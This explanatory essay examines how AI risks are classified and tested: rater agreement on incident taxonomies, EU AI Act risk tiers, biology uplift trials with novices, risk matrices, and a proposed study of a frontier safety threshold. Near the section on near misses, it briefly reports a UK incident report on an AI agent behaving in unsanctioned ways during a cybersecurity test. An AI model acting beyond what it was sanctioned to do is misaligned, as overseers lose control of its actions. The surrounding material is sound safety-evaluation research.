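Agreement seems better when the categories are concrete. The engineers classifying service breakdowns chose between causes such as an infrastructure failure and a wrongly configured model, using a rulebook that two of them had already tested and corrected. In Mengesha and colleagues' study, raters agreed fairly well on whether the harm in question had occurred (0.80 for the cars and 0.87 for the chatbots), but less on whether the incident involved the right kind of people or situation (0.67 and 0.51). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), in which raters independently coded 150 of 1,331 incidents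 involving children, reports acceptable agreement on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on how the AI had failed. News stories usually report who was hurt but often leave out why the software behaved as it did.

These figures are about as good as those for many psychiatric diagnoses, and better than some. But the samples are small, and the raters had often helped write the categories, so people who hadn't would probably agree less. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology designed its classification of AI harms partly to reduce variation between annotators, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that this variation remained a challenge.

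### Sorting systems into the AI Act's tiers

Disagreement matters more when a category has legal force. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments. It allows high-risk systems under strict conditions, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, so that people know they are dealing with AI, and leaves the rest mostly alone. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, or because its use is on a list of sensitive ones, such as hiring. The Commission's advisers estimated in 2021 that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply for one high-risk product.

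Experts disagree on how many risk tiers the EU AI Act has. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) counts three, while Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, count four. The fourth tier is for systems with a duty to inform people. High-risk systems can have that duty too, so it isn't really a separate level of risk.

The first large attempt to apply the tiers was *AI Act* (2023) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. It classified 106 systems for ordinary business functions under drafts of the law, and the result was unclear for 42 of them. Much of the uncertainty came from particular phrases. It was unclear, for example, exactly what "safety component" covered, or when recommending a task to an employee became allocating it. In accounting and finance, seven out of ten systems were unclear, while in marketing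 13 out of 14 were clearly low-risk.

That study is now out of date because the final Act of 2024 differs from the drafts. The Act exempts some systems whose use is on the sensitive list, and appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* warns that the 2023 classifications didn't take this exemption into account. A later study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applied the final Act to 628 German AI startups. A language model classified the products from public descriptions, and experts reviewed the results.

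| | 106 systems, draft law | 628 startups, final law |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1% | 0% |
| High-risk | 18% | 23% |
| Duty to inform people | Not counted separately | 23% |
| Low-risk | 42% | 43% |
| Unclear | 40% | 11% |

The drop from 40% to 11% is encouraging, but it can't all be credited to better wording, since the second study used a different sample and method. Some of the remaining doubt is also unrelated to the law, because a startup's website may not give enough detail about its product.

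The study of startups also concludes that the Commission was wrong to expect only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Its own figure, which leaves out the unclear cases, is 25%, but that is a share of companies, each placed in the tier of its riskiest product. The 628 startups had 2,451 uses of AI, or about 3.9 each, so the 559 that could be classified had roughly 2,180. The published totals don't show how many of those uses were high-risk. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, the share would be 142 / 2,180 = 6.5% of uses, which is within the Commission's range. If all of their uses were high-risk, it would be about 25%.

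To study the people doing the classifying, Schnitzer and colleagues built an online questionnaire based on the final Act and tried it on 78 employees of one very large company, each with their own AI system in mind. In the main round, 21 of 67 people had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about other EU product laws, of which there are 20, each with its own definitions. The term "safety component" also still caused confusion. In an earlier round, some people had misclassified their systems because they considered possible misuse when the question was about intended use.

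Since everyone classified a different system, the study can't show whether two people would classify the same system alike. The 2023 study also left this question open. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.69 among four raters, but they were sorting 87 of the Act's requirements into three types, not classifying AI systems. According to the paper, raters with the same professional background can also agree with each other and still misread the law. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated classifier found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, but the two lowest tiers were hard to tell apart because the Act doesn't define them clearly.

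The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, more than three months after the legal deadline. The draft includes worked examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the high-risk duties now begin in December 2027 for standalone systems and in August 2028 for AI built into products.

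Examples should help with the vague phrases, but the tiers will still depend on what a system is for. An ordinary video generator used for the Wittman deepfake would normally have only transparency duties. The same program would be high-risk if its maker sold it as a tool for influencing elections. A company therefore has some power over its own category, as Tesla does with the driving levels. But Secure Privacy reads the draft as saying that a company can't exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service while encouraging them in its advertising.

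The Commission could test the guidelines by giving the same 100 descriptions to developers, company lawyers and national regulators, with only half the participants receiving the guidelines. It would then publish the full table of answers for each group. Disagreements between companies and regulators would matter most because they can lead to fines.

### When a list looks complete

A long list tends to look complete. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn against reading their own catalogue of unsolved problems that way. They write that an area where they found few problems isn't necessarily in good shape, and may be so poorly understood that nobody can yet say what its problems are.

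The first version of the MIT repository had no subdomain for risks from several AI systems interacting. The team added one in the first big update, but even now only 7% of the source documents mention such risks. The search for source documents left out those in languages other than English and those about a single sector, such as medicine.

Measures of coverage don't reveal gaps like these, because they compare each list with all the lists put together. On average, a source document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the best covers 20. A danger that none of the 74 documents mentions doesn't lower anyone's score. (The figures also change as people repeat them. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported that companies overlook nearly two-thirds of the subdomains. The MIT team had counted what published frameworks contain, which is a different thing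 from what companies do.)

Ecologists have a way of estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and it works for risks too, up to a point. Suppose two teams make lists independently. One finds 12 risks and the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's risks, so it probably found about half of all the risks there are, which makes 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

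The combined list has 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 risks, so about four are missing. If the second team had copied two items from the first team's list in place of two of its own, the overlap would rise to eight and the estimated total would fall from 20 to 15. The combined list would then have 14 risks and seem to lack only one. The more that authors borrow from each other, the more complete their lists appear, and there is a lot of borrowing among the 74 documents.

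### From a named risk to a test

Galdon Clavell and colleagues, of the AI auditing company Eticas, argue that almost all of the 74 or more existing taxonomies only name risks. They write that a taxonomy "functions as a glossary" unless it also gives auditors a test, a measurement, and a rule for deciding how bad the result is.

Eticas demonstrates the missing steps on one risk, the leaking of personal data, using published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. When one person put an email address into the conversation and another asked for it, the model revealed it 0% of the time. The rate rose to 51% after the model was shown one example of such information being given away, and to 84% after three examples. Eticas converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 and grades the model by the worst, which gives it an E, the lowest grade. The average rate, 45%, would have hidden how sharply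 leaks increased after only a few examples.

This is an advance on a bare list, and it's easy to see what evidence would change the grade. But under the worst-result rule, adding a harder test can lower a grade and never raise it, so two auditors using different tests could grade the same model differently. The cut-offs are also judgements. The top severity starts at 60% for this kind of leak, but at 30% when the model has memorised the data in training, because the person concerned then doesn't know their data is exposed. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the cut-offs a first attempt.

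Eticas has an obvious interest in concluding that lists are not enough and that auditing is the hard part. It publishes its list of risks but keeps most of its tests and cut-offs private, so outsiders can check the method on the worked example but must take much of the rest on trust. Its criticism of lists is still fair. Slattery and colleagues recommend their categories to auditors, but an auditor who looked up "privacy" in their repository would find many descriptions of the problem and no way to tell whether a given model had it.

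### Describing risks by dimensions

Chin proposes to describe each risk by its category and also by seven features: whether the harm is intentional, whether the AI succeeds at something bad or fails at something good, whether humans or AI cause the harm, whether it involves one AI system or several, whether the path to it is straightforward, whether it affects outsiders, and whether it is a direct effect or a later consequence. Each feature suggests its own precautions. For example, checking customers' identities helps prevent intentional misuse but not accidents.

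Chin cites psychiatry, where some researchers want to replace diagnoses with dimensions, as a precedent. But psychiatric dimensions, like personality traits, are normally matters of degree, while Chin's have two or three options each, which makes them seven small taxonomies. The dimension for who causes the harm has three options and the other six have two each, so there are 3 × 2⁶ = 192 possible descriptions.

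People would also have to agree on the seven dimensions. If two raters agreed 90% of the time on each dimension, and each agreement was independent of the others, they would give a risk the same full description only 0.9⁷ = 48% of the time. So few people keep all four Myers-Briggs letters for the same reason. Even 90% may be optimistic. Chin classes the harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", which he defines as mostly confined to those directly involved. Another rater might well object that the victims of a released virus are mostly bystanders.

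Still, if two people describe an incident using seven dimensions and disagree on one, they can see exactly where they differ, whereas if they had only put it in different domains, they would know only that they disagreed. Dimensions also work better for new risks, since people can describe a new risk without first inventing a category for it.

### Lists as reminders

The best argument for lists is that people forget things. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 model descriptions on Hugging Face with a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantial. Most still had the template's request to fill them in. The developers who did write something concentrated on bias and technical faults, and rarely mentioned fraud or manipulation, which are common among the recorded incidents. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported at the repository's launch that even the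 most thorough of the original frameworks missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. A developer who reads through 24 subdomains will probably notice a risk she would otherwise have overlooked.

Most of the weaknesses described above matter little when a list is used as a reminder. If a team reads about AI-generated propaganda and decides to label its model's output, it makes no difference whether the entry was under misinformation or malicious use. Overlapping categories may even help, because they give people two chances to notice the same danger. But the list needs to be short enough for people to finish, which favours 24 subdomains over 1,725 entries. It also shouldn't discourage them from thinking about risks it leaves out.

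## Testing whether an AI risk framework predicts harm and improves decisions

Unlike a list that people use as a reminder, a frontier safety framework has to predict harm, because it implies that models past a threshold are more dangerous than models below it and that the required safeguards make them less dangerous. No catastrophe of the kind these frameworks describe has happened yet, so comparing the number of catastrophes on each side of the threshold can't test these predictions.

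### What a clean record shows

Zero isn't worthless as evidence. Suppose each of n comparable trials has the same chance p of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record comes from solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it to medical researchers with more than 30 patients. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes about 4.6, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for any level.

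Count one AI model in public use for one year as a trial. After 100 such model-years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3% per model per year. That isn't very reassuring, since with 50 models in use it would allow 1.5 catastrophes a year. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 quiet model-years. (The true risk could be far below the bound.)

Deciding which model-years are comparable is harder than calculating the bound. A hundred model-years of weak chatbots without a disaster show little about a model that can do things they couldn't. If only five model-years involve models as capable as the newest one, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also asks how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. If investigators would recognise AI's role in only half of the disasters it contributed to, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

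A record without catastrophes also can't show that a framework helped, because a useless framework would have the same record so far. Researchers therefore need to measure events that happen more often than catastrophes and have some connection to them.

### Trials of AI assistance

Anthropic's old weapons threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model, then giving both groups a harmless task that requires similar skills.

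*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks without a teacher. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who scored the work didn't know which group it came from.

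Only nine people succeeded, four with AI and five without, which is too few to show that AI was no help. The 95% interval runs from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it to AI multiplying that rate by 2.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had. People with AI also got further through almost all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times by pooling the tasks, but they added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives "some confidence" that there wasn't a large effect, which seems about right.

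(The participants' own opinions would have been a poor guide. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.)

Studies of work on paper or on a computer found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Assignment wasn't entirely random, since ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order. The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them.

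Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for certain laboratory work. AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to AI, a more worrying result than the 2025 trial's.

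Whether a company judges that a model has crossed a threshold could therefore depend on which kind of study it relied on. The models of 2025 probably did "significantly help" people produce a good plan, but the largest trial didn't show that they significantly helped people finish the lab work.

The 2025 trial also didn't test safeguards, because the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants could switch between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether any particular model had crossed its own company's threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused, despite the safeguards. These are only self-reports, but they suggest that future trials should include a group using models with the filters on.

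### Why trials lag behind new models

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a laboratory, and warns that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run. Two new models appeared during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial, which ended in August. Its results came out the following February.

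*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis had suggested that lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle in one of the tasks. But only about half as many people had been following a workable plan as that analysis implied, partly because the AI models gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence that newer models are safe, although it is good evidence about the older ones, which most people have stopped using. Results also lagged behind new models when Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to settle an ambiguous threshold.

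A shorter task would help. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task stays the same, researchers can repeat the experiment whenever a new model comes out. But a task that fits into a day is less realistic, because it leaves out the setbacks that defeated most people in the eight-week trial.

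### Near misses

Unlike trials, which show what people could do with a model, incident records show what has actually gone wrong. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care, defines a near miss as an unplanned event that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are much more common than disasters, but nobody has even an estimate of the ratio between them for AI, so a count of near misses can't be used to predict the number of disasters. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial accidents, proposed that there were 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. People came to call this a law, although it was only an estimate and nobody tested it for more than thirty years.

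Near misses are more useful for finding out which precaution stopped the harm. Suppose someone who wants to misuse a model has to get past a filter on requests, then a monitor that flags suspicious accounts, then a supplier who checks customers. If one attempt in 10 gets past the filter, one in 20 of those gets past the monitor, and one in 50 of those gets past the supplier, then one attempt in 10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000 succeeds. By the rule of three, testers would need 30,000 attempts with no success to show directly that the success rate is no higher than that, but they could get a rough figure for each barrier from a few hundred attempts.

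But they would have to test each barrier against people good enough to have passed the earlier ones. If half of those people also get past the monitor, and half of those who do then get past the supplier, one attempt in 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 succeeds. Multiplying the separate failure rates as if they were unrelated would make the system look 250 times safer than it is.

Incident counts are hard to compare between models above and below a threshold, because those above it have stronger safeguards, which prevent incidents, and probably closer monitoring, which finds more of them. A company would need to record both blocked and successful attempts and publish them as rates per million conversations. Some organisations report their own near misses. For example, UK AISI has published an incident report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its routine cybersecurity tests.

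### Forecasts scored later, and blinded judgements

Experts can also predict a result before anyone knows it. In a companion study to the 2025 trial, specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted that 27% of participants would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it.

The usual way to score such predictions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Of the 77 people with AI, four succeeded, so a forecast of 27% scores

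(4 × 0.73² + 73 × 0.27²) / 77 = 0.097

If the experts had assumed that AI made no difference and predicted 12% for this group too, they would have scored 0.054.

The forecasters mainly misjudged how hard the tasks were. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 27/12 = 2.25, which falls within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial's results contradict their percentages but don't rule out their estimate of how much AI helps. One trial isn't enough to judge forecasters by, but Hong and colleagues cite other research in which forecasters overestimated effects on average.

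Researchers could test a framework by giving two panels the same evidence about a model and telling only one panel which side of the framework's threshold the company had put it on. Both panels would then forecast trial results and the incident rate. If the panel that knew the classification did no better, the classification did not improve prediction beyond the evidence it was based on.

Blinded threshold judgements are a quicker test. Several teams get the same test results, without the names of the model and its developer, and each decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. People who classify AI incidents already disagree fairly often about how to classify a case, and a threshold is harder to judge. The organisers could also tell half the teams that a crossing leads to a pause in development and the other half that it leads only to a published report. If the first half declared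 fewer crossings on the same evidence, the prospect of a pause would be distorting their judgements.

### When a label makes decisions worse

A label can lead to worse decisions than the numbers it is based on, even when everyone applies it consistently. The best-studied example is the risk matrix, a grid that rates each combination of likelihood and severity with a label such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt risk matrices, but that little research had rigorously tested whether they improved decisions.

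Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A risk is rated high if it is above 0.5 on both scales and medium if it is above 0.5 on only one.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Expected loss (likelihood × severity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.51 | 0.51 | High | 0.26 |
| Risk B | 0.49 | 0.98 | Medium | 0.48 |

A manager who follows the ratings will deal with A first, although B has nearly twice the expected loss. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of the same mistake, which involves two environmental hazards and a matrix from an American military standard.

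The matrix performs worse if severe events tend to be rare, as they often are when people have worked to prevent them. Suppose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A medium risk then has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its expected loss is less than 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A low risk has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its expected loss is at least 0.125. Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low one, and a manager would do better to reverse the labels. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this.

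Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why redrawing the grid can't completely remove the problem. Risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve, while the cells have straight edges, so some cells always mix larger and smaller risks. Cox set only weak conditions, mainly that every risk in the top category should exceed every risk in the bottom one. Yet under these conditions the row for the least likely events can never get the top rating, however severe the events are, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a matrix for unlikely catastrophes.

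A capability threshold can mislead in a similar way to a matrix because it is based only on what a model can do, while the harm also depends on how many malicious people use the model. A model just below the threshold with 100 million users may well be more dangerous than one just above it with 10,000.

### What the defenders say, and what users understand

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept the mathematics and say people should use the ratings with judgement. According to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, the preferred practice is to treat the cells as indicators that assist a decision, although people often state them as clear-cut rules.

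In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested how much the problem matters in practice, using Canadian data on twelve infections that can spread through donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), which is the situation that worried Cox. The matrix's low and medium categories still put the real infections in the right order, but the low category alone covered a thousandfold range of risk. When the researchers generated extra cases that fitted the same pattern, the matrix rated two of them above an infection with a higher estimated risk. They advised people to keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

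Their figures also show how easily someone could misread a low rating. HIV scored 0.1 and the much milder Epstein–Barr virus scored 90, because HIV had become extremely rare in donated blood while nine donors in ten carried Epstein–Barr. HIV's low score does not mean that blood banks can stop screening for it. A low rating for an AI model may likewise depend on safeguards already in place, so a framework should state whether its ratings apply with or without them.

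*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with a total of 2,699 people in the UK. In the first, people compared flood risks using either a matrix or a short text. Those with a standard matrix averaged 7.6 right answers out of 18 and those with text averaged 7.2, but the difference wasn't significant. People given a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner did slightly better than those given text.

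In the second experiment, each step on the scales meant a fivefold increase, but the usual labels were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Replacing them with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. The grid itself made little difference, since text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.9, compared with 10.3 for the standard matrix. The participants were members of the public answering questions about imaginary floods, so the results may not apply to professional risk managers. But they suggest that AI companies should be careful with levels numbered 2, 3 and 4 if they think each step is far bigger than the last.

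### Whether to act on an alarm

A threshold finally has to produce a decision about a particular model. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous. A test gives an alarm for 90% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the safe ones (its specificity). For 1,000 models:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

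Only 90 of the 270 alarms, or one in three, are correct. Someone who hears that the test catches 90% of dangerous models could easily expect nine out of ten alarms to be correct. If only 1% of models were dangerous, about one alarm in 23 would be correct.

An alarm that is usually wrong may still be worth acting on. Safeguards are worth their cost if

chance of danger × cost of a miss > chance of safety × cost of a false alarm

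A false alarm costs the money spent on unnecessary safeguards. A miss costs the loss that safeguards would have prevented, minus the price of those safeguards. After an alarm, the odds that the model is dangerous are one to two, so a company should add safeguards if a miss costs more than twice as much as a false alarm. Without an alarm, the odds are 10 to 720, or one to 72. If a miss costs more than 72 times as much as a false alarm, the company should add safeguards even to models that pass the test, so there is no point in running it.

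The company can also make the test more cautious. Suppose a stricter cutoff catches 99% of dangerous models but clears only 40% of safe ones. With a false alarm costing $100 million, the total costs for 1,000 models are:

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Total if a miss costs $1 billion | Total if a miss costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards for any model | 100 | 0 | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
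| Original test | 10 | 180 | $28 billion | $118 billion |
| More cautious test | 1 | 540 | $55 billion | $64 billion |
| Safeguards for every model | 0 | 900 | $90 billion | $90 billion |

The original test is best if a miss costs $1 billion. If a miss costs $10 billion, the cautious test is best, even though 85% of its alarms are false, and the original test is worse than putting safeguards on everything. Anthropic's rule is a cautious test of this kind, because it treats a model as past a threshold unless the company can show otherwise. Whether the rule is too cautious depends on the costs, so a company can't tell from test results alone.

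These are costs to society as a whole. If a miss costs $1 billion, a company that bears only a tenth of that loss would have too little reason to act on the original test's alarms.

All these numbers are invented. The real sensitivity is hard to measure because nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous or safe. The nearest substitute is to measure how much each model helps people in a trial and see whether the threshold separates the models that help more from those that help less.

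### A study of one framework

The weapons threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would be a good one to study. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the old wording is fairly specific, and other companies' thresholds also depend on how much a model helps people.

The organisers would first collect test results for 40 models from several companies and remove identifying details. They would include many models close to the threshold, since obvious cases would inflate agreement. Ten of the models would appear twice, under different code names and with the results in a different order. Twelve raters, drawn equally from AI companies, government and universities, would work through the 50 files separately, decide whether each model has crossed the threshold, and estimate how likely it is to have done so. The organisers could also add the policy's higher weapons threshold and use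 Guttman's method to check the order of the two thresholds.

The raters' judgments then need to be compared with a simpler rule. One option is to rank the models by their average score on public science tests and flag as many of the top models as the raters flagged by majority vote. Matching the numbers prevents either method from doing better just by flagging more models.

Next comes a trial with a harmless one-day task that about 30% of novices complete when they use the less capable models. The organisers assign 960 people at random to six groups of 160:

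| Group | What participants use |
|---|---|
| 1 | The internet only |
| 2 | Models that neither method flagged |
| 3 | Models that only the raters flagged |
| 4 | Models that only the simple rule flagged |
| 5 | Models that both flagged, without filters |
| 6 | The same models as group 5, with filters |

Groups 3 and 4 are the most informative because models on which the two methods agree can't show which method is better. If the methods rarely disagree, the companies could save effort by using the simple rule. For group 6, the companies would have to adjust their filters to treat the harmless task as forbidden, because otherwise the filters would have nothing to block.

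Before the trial starts, the organisers publish their predictions and the results that would count as failure:

| Claim | Prediction | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree with one another | Kappa of at least 0.6 | Kappa below 0.6 |
| Raters agree with themselves | The same answer on at least 108 of the 120 repeats | Fewer than 108 |
| Flagged models help people more | Group 5 succeeds 15 percentage points more often than group 2 | A gap under 4 points |
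| The threshold beats the simple rule | Group 3 succeeds 15 points more often than group 4 | A gap under 4 points |
| Safeguards reduce the help | Group 6 succeeds 15 points less often than group 5 | A gap under 4 points |

The 4-point cutoff is based on the size of the groups. With 160 people in each, the 95% interval extends about 10.5 points on either side of the measured gap. A gap under 4 points would therefore rule out the predicted 15, and one above 11 would rule out zero. Anything in between would be inconclusive, and the organisers should say so in advance to avoid an argument like the one that followed the 2025 trial. The other cutoffs are judgement calls. The organisers should also use several models in each group so that one unusual model doesn't determine the result.

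A final experiment would test which information leads to better decisions. A few hundred officials and managers would each divide a fixed safety budget among ten of the models. They would be randomly split into thirds, with one group seeing only a label for which side of the threshold each model is on, another seeing only the raters' probabilities, and the last seeing both. The organisers would use the trial results to calculate how much dangerous help each person's allocation would have prevented. If people with only the label did clearly worse than people with only the probabilities, the company should publish the probabilities.

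Several organisations could run parts of this testing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of government tests of frontier models. AISI also commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), an outside trial of how much AI helps people below expert level. Active Site has run the eight-week laboratory trial, and METR has tried the one-day format. Ziosi and colleagues list AI companies, regulators, standards bodies and outside evaluators as the groups best placed to solve such problems. For this testing, the companies would have to supply the test results and the unfiltered models.

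AI companies could also help pay for the proposed trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the 2025 trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design. The proposed trial would take about 7,700 hours of participants' time, roughly a third as much as the 2025 trial, so the organisers could repeat it when the models change.
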